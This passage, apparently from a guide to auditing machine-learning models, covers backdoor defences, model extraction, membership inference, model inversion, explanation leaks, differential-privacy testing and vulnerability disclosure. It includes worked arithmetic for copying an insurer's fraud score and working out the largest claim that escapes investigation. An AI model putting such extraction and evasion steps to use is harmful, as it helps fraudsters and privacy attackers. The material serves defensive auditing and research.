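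*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers who can only poison data are in a weaker position. If the model learned to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn to recognise it through the same training procedure. A trigger too hard for that defender to learn would also have been too hard for the model. In experiments on four language models, attackers and defenders succeeded or failed together.

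This result would help the insurer most after an attack, when investigators have collected claims that trigger the backdoor and can work out the rule behind them. It gives an auditor no way to detect a backdoor, and it does not cover developers who tamper with the parameters or the random numbers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Another approach is to make backdoors harmless without detecting them, since some are undetectable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025) that this is possible when the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern, such as one close to a linear function of the inputs. The defender works out the answer for one case from the model's answers to other cases, which are unlikely to contain the trigger.

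In the fraud score example, the dishonest programmer's software passes any claim for exactly 7,312.48. The insurer can score such a claim without submitting it to the model. It gets the model's scores for otherwise identical claims of 7,212.48 and 7,412.48 and converts them back to z, which gives 1.206 and 1.306. The average, 1.256, corresponds to a score of 0.78, so the insurer investigates the claim. This avoids the backdoor even if the insurer doesn't know it exists. The published method uses many random cases, because an attacker who could predict which neighbours the insurer would ask about could corrupt those too.

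The method has limited practical value because it assumes a simple pattern. An insurer that knows its fraud risk is nearly linear could more easily replace the old model with a new logistic regression trained on checked data. A hospital could not rely on the method for an X-ray classifier, because the relationship between an image's pixels and a diagnosis is far from linear.

A hospital that buys a finished classifier usually can't retrain it. The hospital's auditor can still search for triggers and should record who supplied the training data, who ran the training and who controlled the random numbers. If the developer did all three, the hospital has to decide how far it trusts that developer, because no test of the finished file can rule out a well-made backdoor.

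## Testing whether the model or its training data can be stolen

Some attacks extract information about a model or its training data. In model extraction, the attacker uses a model's answers to queries to reconstruct the model or build a close copy. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. In model inversion, the attacker infers hidden facts about a person from the model's outputs. All three can work through an ordinary customer account, so an auditor can try them without breaking into anything.

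### Copying the fraud score with four queries

Suppose the insurer's website showed customers their exact fraud score. An attacker who knows the type of model could recover its four parameters with four test claims, just as an auditor could. Calculating the log-odds of a score, ln(p / (1 − p)), reverses the formula that turned z into p, so each score gives the attacker one value of z.

| Claim in thousands, claims last year, years as customer | Score | Log-odds (z) | Parameter recovered |
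|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.0474 | −3.0 | Constant: −3 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.0759 | −2.5 | Amount: −2.5 + 3 = 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.1419 | −1.8 | Past claims: −1.8 + 3 = 1.2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.0356 | −3.3 | Years: −3.3 + 3 = −0.3 |

The website might reject some of these, since nobody claims zero and a brand-new customer can't have claimed last year. Four realistic claims would work just as well, as long as each provides information the others don't.

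Rounding the scores makes the copy less exact. With two decimals, the four answers are 0.05, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.04, and the same calculation gives −2.94, 0.50, 1.13 and −0.23. This copy puts the limit for the customer in the running example at about 4,550 instead of 4,800, which is close enough for a cautious fraudster to use. Better queries recover some of the lost precision. A claim of 6,000 with no past claims scores 0.50 for a new customer and 0.05 for a customer of ten years. Dividing the difference in log-odds by ten gives −0.29 per year, almost the true value.

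If the website shows only whether the insurer will investigate, the attacker can repeat the halving search for three kinds of customer. The limit is 6,000 for a new customer, 6,600 for a customer of one year, and 4,200 for a customer of one year who claimed last year. From about thirty queries, the attacker learns that each year raises the limit by 600 and each past claim lowers it by 2,400, which is enough to predict every decision. The attacker still doesn't know the scores, but they are of little use for committing fraud.

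Complex models are harder to copy because they have more unknowns and no simple equations to solve for them. The attacker usually collects many of the model's outputs and trains a new model to reproduce them. The attacker can then focus further queries on the cases where the new model's predictions are least certain.

### What a copy cost on Amazon and BigML

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured what it takes to copy a model. They first copied models running on their own computers, then models hosted by Amazon and BigML, two companies that let customers train models and query them online. At both companies, they attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts.

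| Target | Answers available | Queries | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regressions | Precise scores | 41 on average | 100% |
| Two-class logistic regressions | Class only | 827 on average | Over 99% |
| Neural network with 2,225 parameters | Precise scores | 11,125 | 99.96% |
| Small neural networks | Class only | 108,200 on average | 99.2% |
| Income model at Amazon | Precise scores | 1,485 | 100% |
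| Credit decision tree at BigML | Precise scores | 1,150 | 100% |

Copying the Amazon model cost 15 cents. The decision tree sends each case through a series of yes-or-no questions to an end point. No equation connects the inputs to the score, so copying the tree needed a different method. Tramèr and colleagues used the score to recognise each end point, then varied one feature at a time to find where the path changed.

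Rounding scores to four or five decimals did nothing to protect models that sort cases into several classes. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than an attack that used only the predicted class. The services have changed since 2016, but the arithmetic for a logistic regression is the same. Limiting the number of queries won't stop an attack that needs only four.

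An auditor should measure how often the copy agrees with the original rather than how accurate the copy is, because two equally accurate models can make different mistakes. A copy may agree on 99 per cent of ordinary claims but miss a rare branch of a decision tree, so it helps to also test invented cases from across the whole range of inputs. The most useful result is a curve of agreement against the number of queries, which the commissioner can compare with the number a customer can send in a day.

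How much a theft matters depends on what the owner loses. A company that charges per query for credit scores would lose its product. The insurer's audit plan left out the risk of a thief selling the parameters because they would fetch little. The greater danger to the insurer is that a fraudster can practise on a stolen copy and then use what works on the real model.

### The Proofpoint email filter

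Scores can also reach an attacker by accident. Proofpoint sells companies a filter for unwanted email, and the filter wrote its scores into message headers, the technical lines that most readers never see. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) explains that anyone who collected these scores could train a copy of the model, learn from it what scored well, and write malicious emails accordingly. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers built such a copy and used it to get past the live system. They presented the work at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019.

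An outsider wouldn't normally see the headers of someone else's email. But if a company's mail server accepted a message addressed to a nonexistent employee, it could return the message with the scores still in the headers.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that the flaw affected every version of the product but disputed how useful a copy would be. It said the copied score was an intermediate result that the product didn't use directly to block spam. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient. The company rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10, based on a small loss of secrecy and no effect on the filter's integrity. It recommended that customers reject mail to nonexistent recipients, and said they could leave the scores out of the headers without making the filter less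 effective.

Some of this is convincing, because a copy of a constantly changing model will go out of date and, as in the Cylance case, another component may stop what the model misses. However, Proofpoint gave no measurements of how quickly a copy became less useful, and general lessons about which words improve an email's score may still apply after many updates. An auditor could find out by building a copy, waiting a week, and counting how many emails written with its help still get through the complete product. The easier lesson for other models is to trace where the scores go, since a hospital might hide a risk score from patients on its website but print it in a letter to the family doctor.

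### Deciding who was in the training data

In a membership test, the attacker already has all or most of a person's record and wants to know whether the developer used it to train the model. Learning that a patient's record was used reveals little about them if the training data came from a general hospital, but it reveals a diagnosis if the data came from an HIV clinic.

The simplest attack classifies a record as training data if the model's error on it is small, because models tend to fit their training records better than new ones. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on an image classifier. When half the images came from the training data, the attack was right 60 per cent of the time. But among the 1 per cent of images with the smallest error, where it was most confident, it was right only 48 per cent of the time.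 Those images were so easy that the model would have recognised them whether or not it had trained on them.

Their likelihood-ratio attack therefore judges each record by its own standard. The attacker trains many substitute models, which researchers call shadow models, on random selections of similar data. Half of them include the record in question and half do not. The attacker notes the log-odds that each substitute gives to the record's correct class, and fits one bell curve to the models that saw the record and another to those that didn't. The last step is to put the same record to the real model and see which curve fits its answer better:

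likelihood ratio = probability density if the record was in / probability density if it was out

Suppose the substitute models trained on a patient's record give log-odds of 4 on average, and the others give 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The hospital's model gives 3.5. This answer is e^(−0.125) / e^(−3.125) = e³, or about 20, times as likely if the record was in the training data than if it wasn't. For a record that is easy to predict, both groups might average 4, and the same answer wouldn't show whether the record was in the training data.

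### Why the false-positive rate has to be low

Average accuracy is a poor measure of such an attack. An attack that identifies one person in a thousand with certainty and guesses about everyone else has the same average accuracy as one that is right about each person 50.05 per cent of the time, but only the first exposes anyone. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate, the share of members correctly identified as members, at a fixed, very low false-positive rate, the share of non-members wrongly identified as members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, their attack found 8.4 per cent of the members in one set of images and 27.6 per cent in a harder one. The simple attack found practically none in either.

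As with TrojAI's backdoor detectors, how far to trust an accusation also depends on the base rate, here the share of members among the candidates. If π is that share, then:

share of accusations that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose an attack with a true-positive rate (TPR) of 10 per cent and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1 per cent is applied to 10,000 people.

| Members among the 10,000 | Correctly accused | Wrongly accused | Accusations that are right |
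|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 100 | 10 | 99 | 9% |

Most experiments use equal numbers of members and outsiders, which makes the attack look more accurate than it would be if members were rare. The bottom row is closer to the situation of someone who tests the population of a town against a clinic's model. The top row may apply to an employer who already knows that a job applicant attended one of two clinics.

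*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) repeated the likelihood-ratio attack on models whose developers had taken ordinary care to prevent overfitting, which is when a model fits its training records much better than new ones. On images, these precautions cut the share of training records the attack identified from 10.3 to 2.7 per cent, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Starting from a model already trained on other images cut the share to 0.5 per cent. The models' accuracy improved in both cases. On a table of shopping records, the share fell from 4.5 to 0.8 per cent, but the model's accuracy fell by almost two percentage points.

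Their attacker also had to use substitute models to set the threshold for labelling a record as part of the training data, because an outsider can't tune it on the real training data. On the more carefully trained image model, 91 per cent of the records labelled as members were correct if one candidate in ten was a member, and 67 per cent if one in a hundred was. The second figure varied greatly between models. An auditor who knows the true members can choose the best possible threshold, but should then describe the result as a worst case.

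### Misleading membership tests

An attack's average success rate can hide a person at very high risk. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an attack found 4 per cent of members on average but could identify one particular record 99.9 per cent of the time, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent in both cases. In a hospital, such a record might belong to the only patient with a rare combination of diseases. An auditor should therefore report the most exposed records separately, and train enough substitute models to judge each of those records individually.

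The usual procedure can also exaggerate the risk. Auditors often draw every substitute's training data from the same limited collection, using half of it each time. The selections overlap, so the substitutes resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would, and the two bell curves look too narrow. Jälkö and colleagues estimate that this can halve the apparent variance, which would make an attack with a true area under the ROC curve of 0.76 appear to reach 0.84. The simplest form of their correction requires no further training.

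An outside auditor may also have no examples of the class being audited, for instance when a hospital will not release records of a rare disease. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks under this condition. Substitute models that have never seen a class can't recognise it, so almost any confidence in the real model looks like a sign that the record was in the training data. On one set of images, the likelihood-ratio attack found 1.4 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, which is little better than chance. An alternative found 3.8 per cent. It trains one small model on records known to be outside the training data, to predict a score that such records would rarely exceed, and flags any record that scores higher as a member.

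Before running the full test, an auditor can do a check that takes little computing. Jebreel and Sánchez divide the model's average error on new records by its average error on training records. For one of their image models, the measures against overfitting cut this ratio from 71 to 1.9 and hardly changed accuracy on new images. A high ratio is a good reason to run the full test. A low ratio is less conclusive, because an average can hide individual records that are exposed. They also found that the lists of exposed records differed greatly from one training run to the next, so a developer shouldn't delete the records identified in a single test and assume that the rest are safe.

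### Model inversion and the warfarin dispute

Warfarin is a blood thinner, and the right dose depends partly on a patient's genes. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) studied a model that recommends a dose from genetic variants and facts such as age and weight. An attacker who has the model and knows a patient's dose, age, weight and similar facts can try each possible variant in the formula and choose the one that best explains the dose, allowing for how common each variant is. For example, if a hypothetical formula gave 35 milligrams a week without a variant and 21 with it, a patient who takes 22 probably has the variant.

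The researchers found that the attack predicted patients' variants better than guessing from how common the variants were. Critics, including Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, objected that the attack mostly used the medical fact that people with certain variants need less warfarin. Anyone who knows this can draw conclusions about a patient who wasn't in the study. On this view, the model reveals a biological correlation, and the only way to prevent the inference would be not to discover that correlation.

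The objection seems right about most of the effect, but it doesn't settle whether the model also exposed the people it was trained on. Fredrikson and colleagues reported somewhat better guesses for those patients than for others. An auditor can separate the two effects by comparing several ways of making the same guess. Suppose that, out of 100 patients, guessing the most common variant is right for 45 and using the published correlation is right for 61. Inverting the model is right for 62 of 100 patients who weren't in the training data and 69 of 100 who were. For patients outside the training data, the model then adds almost nothing to the published correlation, and the gap of seven between the two groups may be a leak from the training data. With only 100 patients in each group, that gap could easily be chance, so a real test would need more patients.

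The medical objection is weaker when each class stands for one person, as in face recognition. An attacker who finds the image that a model associates most strongly with an employee's name may get a recognisable picture of that employee. Extracting a copy of the model first and inverting the copy takes fewer queries. In one experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, this method took 41,216 queries to recover the faces of 40 people, while inverting the original model directly would have taken about 800,000.

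### Testing a claim of differential privacy

Differential privacy, the method of adding noise that NIST's outline names without setting its strength, has a second parameter besides ε. Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, give the full definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results S:

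Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε gives strong protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails. Developers usually cap each record's influence at each training step before adding noise.

The definition also limits membership inference, because an attacker's accusation is just another result that depends on the training data:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, an attack with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent can find at most about 2.7 per cent of the training records. If ε is 5, this limit exceeds 100 per cent and so rules nothing out. A second limit, on the share of training records the attack misses, still allows it to find 99 per cent of them.

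An auditor can turn the inequality round to test a developer's claim:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose a developer claims an ε of 1, and an attack correctly identifies 100 of 1,000 members but wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 outsiders as members. The formula gives ln(0.10 / 0.01) = 2.3, which is above the claimed value. Luck could explain part of the difference, so the auditor should use the lower end of the confidence interval for members, about 8.2 per cent, and the upper end for outsiders, about 1.8 per cent. The result is 1.5, which still contradicts the claim. This calculation treats the 2,000 results as independent, which they may not be if all the members went into the same model. Melis and colleagues include a different statistical method for that case.

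The test can refute a claim but can't confirm it, because a low figure may only mean that the attack was weak. On the same image model, Melis and colleagues obtained 2.37 with the full likelihood-ratio attack and 1.11 with a version that needs less computation and trains no substitute models on the records in question. Their software also reports the upper end of the confidence interval, which suits a developer looking for possible problems, but an auditor who wants to disprove a claim needs the lower end. If the attack fails, the auditor still has to read the code to check whether the program adds the noise. The auditor also has to check what counts as a record, because a guarantee that covers one hospital visit gives much less protection to a patient with twenty visits.

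Differential privacy can make a model less safe to use. Fredrikson and colleagues simulated clinical trials of warfarin models and found that when they added enough noise to stop their attack, the simulated patients had more strokes, bleeding and deaths. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent someone from stealing the model itself. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training program that ignores its data and sets every parameter to zero, which is perfectly private even though an attacker can still extract the parameters.

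Fixing one weakness can also make another worse. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), a free collection of attacks and defences, notes that adversarial training against evasion can make privacy attacks easier. A retest after adversarial training should therefore include a membership test, even if the original audit found no leak.

### Checking models before they leave secure research environments

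Medical researchers already face a version of this audit. Many work in trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where they can analyse patients' records but can't take them away. Staff check everything researchers want to take out. Tables of results are fairly simple to check, and many environments require every number in them to be based on at least five people. A trained model is much harder to check, because nobody can tell from looking at its parameters whether they contain somebody's record.

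Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues (2022) interviewed operators of 22 trusted research environments, mostly in the United Kingdom, for *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments*. Five environments allowed researchers to take out AI models, eight prohibited it, and five would consider allowing it in future. Operators of nine said that checking algorithms and software was very difficult, partly because a dishonest researcher could hide patients' data among a model's parameters. No operator thought that software could replace human checkers.

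GRAIMATTER, a British project, published recommendations for these checks in the same year. It advised researchers and staff to plan for a model's release from the start and to consider the risk before and after training. SACRO-ML, a free software package that grew out of this work, can warn a researcher during training about settings that tend to expose individuals. It can also run membership and other attacks on the finished model and produce a report for the person who decides whether to release the model.

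Some of its checks don't require attacking the model. If only two patients reached one of a decision tree's end points, releasing the tree is effectively publishing a table with two people in one cell, which the ordinary rule of five would forbid. Other models are inherently unsafe because their parameters include training records. Tramèr and colleagues recovered recognisable handwritten digits from such a model.

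The practice is a good model for hospitals that sell or share their own risk scores, because the check happens while someone can still refuse to release the model. Its attacks are better at detecting accidental leaks than deliberate ones. If a researcher hid encrypted records across the last digits of a neural network's parameters, the model might still pass every membership test. If the environment's staff suspect this, they could retrain the model themselves from the researcher's code and release their own version.

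### Leaks through explanations

Customers, patients and regulators often ask why a model reached a decision, but a good explanation can give an attacker information that the score alone does not. *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) surveys 25 studies that used explanations to copy models, identify training records or recover private inputs.

Suppose the insurer tells the customer in the running example that the claim of 6,000 added 3.0 to z, last year's claim added 1.2, and two years as a customer subtracted 0.6. Dividing each contribution by the corresponding figure for the customer gives all three weights. If the insurer also gives the score, the constant can be calculated too, so one query replaces four. A counterfactual explanation instead states the smallest change that would have altered the decision, such as "you would not have been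 investigated for a claim under 4,800". Three counterfactuals replace the thirty queries in the label-only attack.

Explanations also make larger models easier to copy. Oksuz and colleagues report that, for a small image network, ten gradient explanations were as useful for training a copy as 1,000 plain labels. According to the survey, Khouna and colleagues have recovered random forests exactly from counterfactuals, although Tramèr and colleagues had earlier suspected that forests would be harder to copy.

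Counterfactuals can also reveal whether a record was in the training data, because the size of the change needed to alter the decision may differ between training records and new ones. In one test on home loans, an attack using this difference identified about 5 per cent of training records at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, while several tests on other data did little better than chance. The effect depends on the model and on how the program selects its counterfactuals, so the auditor has to test the combination the bank uses.

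An explanation can reveal personal details about someone who was never in the training data. Anyone who knows the insurer's weights and finds the customer's letter can work backwards from its figures of 3.0, 1.2 and −0.6 to a claim of 6,000, one earlier claim and two years as a customer. The survey describes a similar attack on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Differentially private training does not prevent this, because it protects only the records used for training.

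To find out how much an explanation adds to a leak, the auditor should run the same attack with and without it, keeping the number of queries and everything else the same. Oksuz and colleagues warn that many published attacks changed several things at once, so their results don't show how much of the leak came from the explanation. They also describe a defence that disguised a model's scores but left the explanations untouched, and membership attacks still worked well through the explanations.

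The insurer could name the two facts that counted most against a claim, without numbers, and send the full calculation only to an investigator or a court. The auditor could then repeat the extraction test with the shorter letter and see how many more queries it takes. Refusing all explanations would be a poor remedy. It would be unlawful in some cases, and it might not work, since an attacker can often build explanations from the model's ordinary answers.

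## Reporting findings to commissioners and developers

An auditor who copies an insurer's fraud-scoring model has found a weakness, but the insurer is no safer until someone repairs it. The developer must be able to reproduce the fault, and the insurer must decide whether repairing it is worth the cost and inconvenience. The auditor must then check that the repair worked.

### From discovery to closure

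Most findings can wait for the report, but a critical one can't, because an attacker could use the weakness while the auditor is still writing. If an auditor found that any of an insurer's customers could change the model's decision threshold, the auditor should stop testing, phone named contacts at the insurer and the developer the same day, and send them the details in encrypted form. All three parties should agree on those contacts, and on what counts as critical, before the tests start.

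The auditor puts the other findings in a draft report and sends it to the developer for a factual check. The developer can point out a wrong version number or an overlooked safeguard, but can't negotiate the conclusions. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) did something similar when it examined nine government algorithms in 2022. According to its full report, *Algoritmes getoetst*, at least two people made each assessment before the whole team discussed it. The auditors then sent their assessments to the organisations concerned and revised them in response to comments and further documents.

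Next, the developer answers each finding in writing. A useful answer states whether the developer accepts or disputes the finding, describes the repair, and gives a date and a responsible person. The auditor cannot check a general promise to take security seriously. After the repair, the auditor retests the model by repeating the original attack, trying close variants of it, and checking that the model still works on ordinary cases.

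A finding closes when the retest succeeds or when the commissioner accepts the residual risk. The developer shouldn't be the one to accept it, because the commissioner and its customers or patients will bear any loss. Whoever accepts the risk should sign for it, give reasons and set an expiry date, because a temporary exception may otherwise last for years. The Court of Audit graded residual risk as low, medium or high. It started at high wherever a safeguard didn't work, and lowered the grade only if the circumstances or other safeguards justified it. This default is sensible because it makes the organisation show that the risk is small. If the parties have agreed to publish the findings, publication normally comes last.

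### A complete finding for the fraud score

Suppose the insurer's website has a preview page where customers can enter a claim before they submit it. The page shows only whether an investigator would look at the claim, but the data sent to the customer's browser include the exact probability, which anyone can read with the browser's built-in tools. The auditor noticed the probability while testing trimmed claims and has to report it, even though the audit plan had left out theft of the parameters.

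The auditor entered four claims for three invented customers in a test copy:

| Claim in thousands, claims last year, years as customer | Probability returned | Log-odds (z) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.0911 | −2.3 |
| 6, 0, 1 | 0.4256 | −0.3 |
| 6, 1, 1 | 0.7109 | 0.9 |
| 6, 1, 3 | 0.5744 | 0.3 |

Each row differs from the one above it in a single feature, so the four answers give all four parameters, as in the earlier extraction test. The complete finding could read as follows.

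| Part | Finding 7: the claim preview reveals exact probabilities |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The insurer's security policy allows customers to learn the decision but not the score |
| Evidence | Four previews gave all four parameters. The copy agreed with the original on 500 of 500 further test claims |
| Attacker's needs | Three accounts with different histories, four previews and a calculator |
| Consequence | A fraudster can calculate the largest claim that will pass, for any customer, without filing a claim |
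| Severity | Medium. The attack is easy, but it changes no data and each false claim that passes is limited in size |
| Quick remedy | Remove the probability from the data sent to the browser |
| Lasting remedy | Score claims only after customers submit them, and limit attempts per person instead of per account |
| Retest | Repeat the four previews, look for the score in error messages, letters and the phone app, and check that the old interface is off. Then search for the limit using decisions alone, and report how many attempts it takes |

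An attacker who wants to find only their own limit needs even less. The customer in the running example gets 0.2891 for a claim of 3,000 and 0.5250 for one of 5,000, which correspond to z values of −0.9 and 0.1. A straight line through these two points crosses zero at a claim of 4,800.

The quick remedy stops this calculation but doesn't close the finding, because a gang could still find the limit by repeated halving in about ten previews. The lasting remedy requires a submitted claim for every attempt, which leaves a record and may lead to an investigation. A patient gang could still learn something from the outcomes of the claims it submits. The insurer might accept that remaining risk for a year and ask for a new test when the model changes.

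### One finding, two documents

The insurer's managers need to know that customers can find out how much they can claim without investigation, what this could cost, and what they have to decide, but they don't need the log-odds. In the trimming test, 46 of 200 confirmed frauds would have passed if the claim had been cut by up to a quarter. At an average payout of 4,500, the loss would be about 207,000. The auditor should say that this figure assumes all of those fraudsters knew their limit and leaves out frauds nobody detected. The managers, not the developer, then have to weigh the loss against the convenience of the preview page, which honest customers may use to check their forms.

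The developer needs the exact inputs and outputs, the software version, the account settings, the time of each test, and the difference between the expected and actual results. A small program that repeats the attack is even more useful, because the developer can run it after every update. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that users of a model hosted by its developer often can't tell which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a fault once the developer has changed the model. The auditor should therefore save the evidence before reporting a fault.

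Separate documents also limit leaks, because the managers' summary can leave out working attack programs, which board members don't need. But the auditor should write both documents and use the same finding numbers and severity ratings in each. A developer who writes the summary could turn "any customer can copy the model" into "the preview page returns more data than necessary".

### What a CVSS score captures

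Security teams often have hundreds of weaknesses to repair and need a common way to rank them. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easy a weakness is to exploit with the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 3.1 has a formula that an auditor can work through by hand. For a weakness whose effects stay within one system, it is:

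impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. If all three are 0, the base score is 0. The other four terms are the attack's route, its complexity, the privileges it requires, and whether another user has to act.

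For Finding 7, the attacker works over the internet (0.85), needs no unusual conditions (0.77), has an ordinary account (0.62) and needs nobody's help (0.85), so exploitability is 2.84. With a low loss of confidentiality and no other loss, impact is 1.41 and the score is 4.3, which CVSS classes as medium. If the auditor also counts a low loss of integrity, because a fraudster can use the copy to get false claims accepted, the score rises to 5.4. The same formula gives Proofpoint's rating of 3.7 for the leak in its email filter, where the attack is more complex but needs no account. A score alone may not reveal a disagreement about how a stolen copy could be used, so the auditor should always list the choices behind the score.

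### Weaknesses that work only some of the time

The CVSS base score does not include an attack's success rate. Suppose one trick gets 3 per cent of false claims past the fraud score and another gets 60 per cent past. An auditor could reasonably give both the same CVSS score, because both need only a customer account and attack complexity can only be rated low or high. Version 4.0, released in 2023, has a separate entry for conditions that an attack depends on, but that entry also has only two values.

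The risk also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A trick that works 3 per cent of the time has about a 46 per cent chance of working at least once in twenty attempts. The same claim always gets the same fraud score, so the attacker would have to vary the claims, and the attempts may not be independent. Still, limiting attempts can lower the risk a great deal without changing the model, though the CVSS score may stay the same.

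Reporting is also difficult because every predictive model makes mistakes. Cattell and colleagues note that a report of one missed spam email is of little use, and that even thousands of misses may call for only ordinary retraining. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get around the filter. They add that some mistakes are unacceptable even once, so a weakness can be serious even if it rarely causes mistakes.

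The auditor has to separate the attack's effect from the model's ordinary errors. If 20 of 100 false claims pass unaltered and 45 pass after the attacker changes them, the attack adds 25 percentage points. Reporting only the 45 would exaggerate its effect. With so few claims, the true increase could be eight points higher or lower. For this kind of finding, it seems best to give the CVSS score if the developer's repair system requires one, alongside the success rate before and after the attack, the number of attempts and the harm from each success. The commissioner should rank the findings by those figures.

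### Coordinated disclosure

An uninvited researcher who finds a weakness has no contract specifying whom to tell. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the developer privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Cattell and colleagues trace the practice back about 30 years in software security. The FDA requires it of medical device companies, and EU law requires it of software manufacturers. A public catalogue called CVE gives each known vulnerability a number, so that people can tell whether they are discussing the same one.

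Predictive models don't fit the CVE system well. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues identified only two machine-learning entries in its catalogue, one of them for Proofpoint's filter. A coordination centre published a note on the evasion of Cylance's malware detector, but no CVE number was assigned. Cattell and colleagues propose reporting "flaws" instead, meaning unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and scope, and having an independent panel settle disputes. Because a developer could avoid criticism by stating a very narrow scope, the proposal would also extend the scope to common uses the developer hadn't foreseen.

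A proposal from 2025, by 34 authors in fields from machine learning to law, deals with general-purpose AI such as chatbots. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its four main parts:

- **A standard flaw report** describes the system, the time, the fault, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. Where possible, it also gives the frequency of the bad outputs.
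- **Legal protection** is a safe harbour for researchers who follow the developer's published rules.
- **Flaw bounties** are payments for reports, and cover safety problems as well as security ones.
- **A coordination centre** receives reports and passes them to every affected company, because the same fault often appears in several systems.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. The researchers consulted 49 experts and found that people who report flaws want short forms, while those who receive the reports want enough detail to act. Their own form has six required fields, asks further questions depending on the answers, and can send one report to several organisations.

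### A risk model used by many hospitals

Suppose 60 hospitals use the same model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff at one hospital discover that leaving a laboratory result blank lowers the model's risk score enough to prevent an alarm, and that staff on a busy ward have been doing this deliberately.

A standard report would help the other 59 hospitals, but it would need different fields from a chatbot report. Hospitals may set different alarm thresholds and handle missing results differently, so the trick might stop 30 per cent of alarms in one hospital and 5 per cent in another. The report should include those settings, along with invented patient records that reproduce the fault, so that nobody has to send real ones.

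The coordination centre would also suit predictive models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that organisations could subscribe to tags, so Meta, for example, would receive reports about one of its language models. A hospital could subscribe to the name of every risk model it uses. If only one company sells the sepsis model, it could use its own customer list to warn hospitals. A centre is more useful if that company refuses, or if several companies built their models with the same faulty component.

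Legal protection matters less to a hired auditor than to a nurse or hospital data analyst who notices a fault. Their employer may have signed a contract that forbids sharing test results. Hospitals could remove such clauses when they buy a model. A developer's promise of legal protection can't give anyone permission to experiment on real patients or read their records.

Bounties are the hardest part to transfer from chatbots to predictive models. Anyone can open a chatbot account, but few outsiders can use a hospital's risk model, and a payment might tempt an insider to test it during someone's treatment. A bounty would make sense only with a separate copy of the model and invented patients, and the money might be better spent on an audit.

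### Redaction, delay and veto

Developers have good reasons to want some control over publication. Detailed instructions for exploiting a flaw help attackers until every customer has installed the fix, and a draft may contain trade secrets, personal data or mistakes. A developer with no say might refuse the audit, which would leave the commissioner with less evidence than a confidential report would provide.

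A developer could also use these powers to protect sales, by postponing a report until after a large contract is signed or calling the most embarrassing evidence confidential. Delay also creates a security risk, because attackers may already know about the weakness while customers who could protect themselves don't. A veto makes even favourable reports less informative. If ten products are audited and four developers suppress bad results, the public sees six favourable reports and no unfavourable ones.

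Delay is the easiest of the three to justify, provided it has an end date. Many software researchers allow about 90 days. The insurer would need much less time, because it could remove a probability from its website in a day. Retraining a sepsis model and running new clinical tests might take longer than 90 days. Customers who can do something about the weakness should get a private warning in the meantime.

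Redacting attack instructions and personal data is reasonable if the published report shows where text is missing and why, and if the commissioner receives the full version. If the developer merely disagrees with a finding, the auditor can print the developer's reply next to it. A veto over publication is much harder to defend. A commissioner may still prefer a secret audit to none, but the contract should then forbid the developer from advertising the result.

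### Nine Dutch government algorithms

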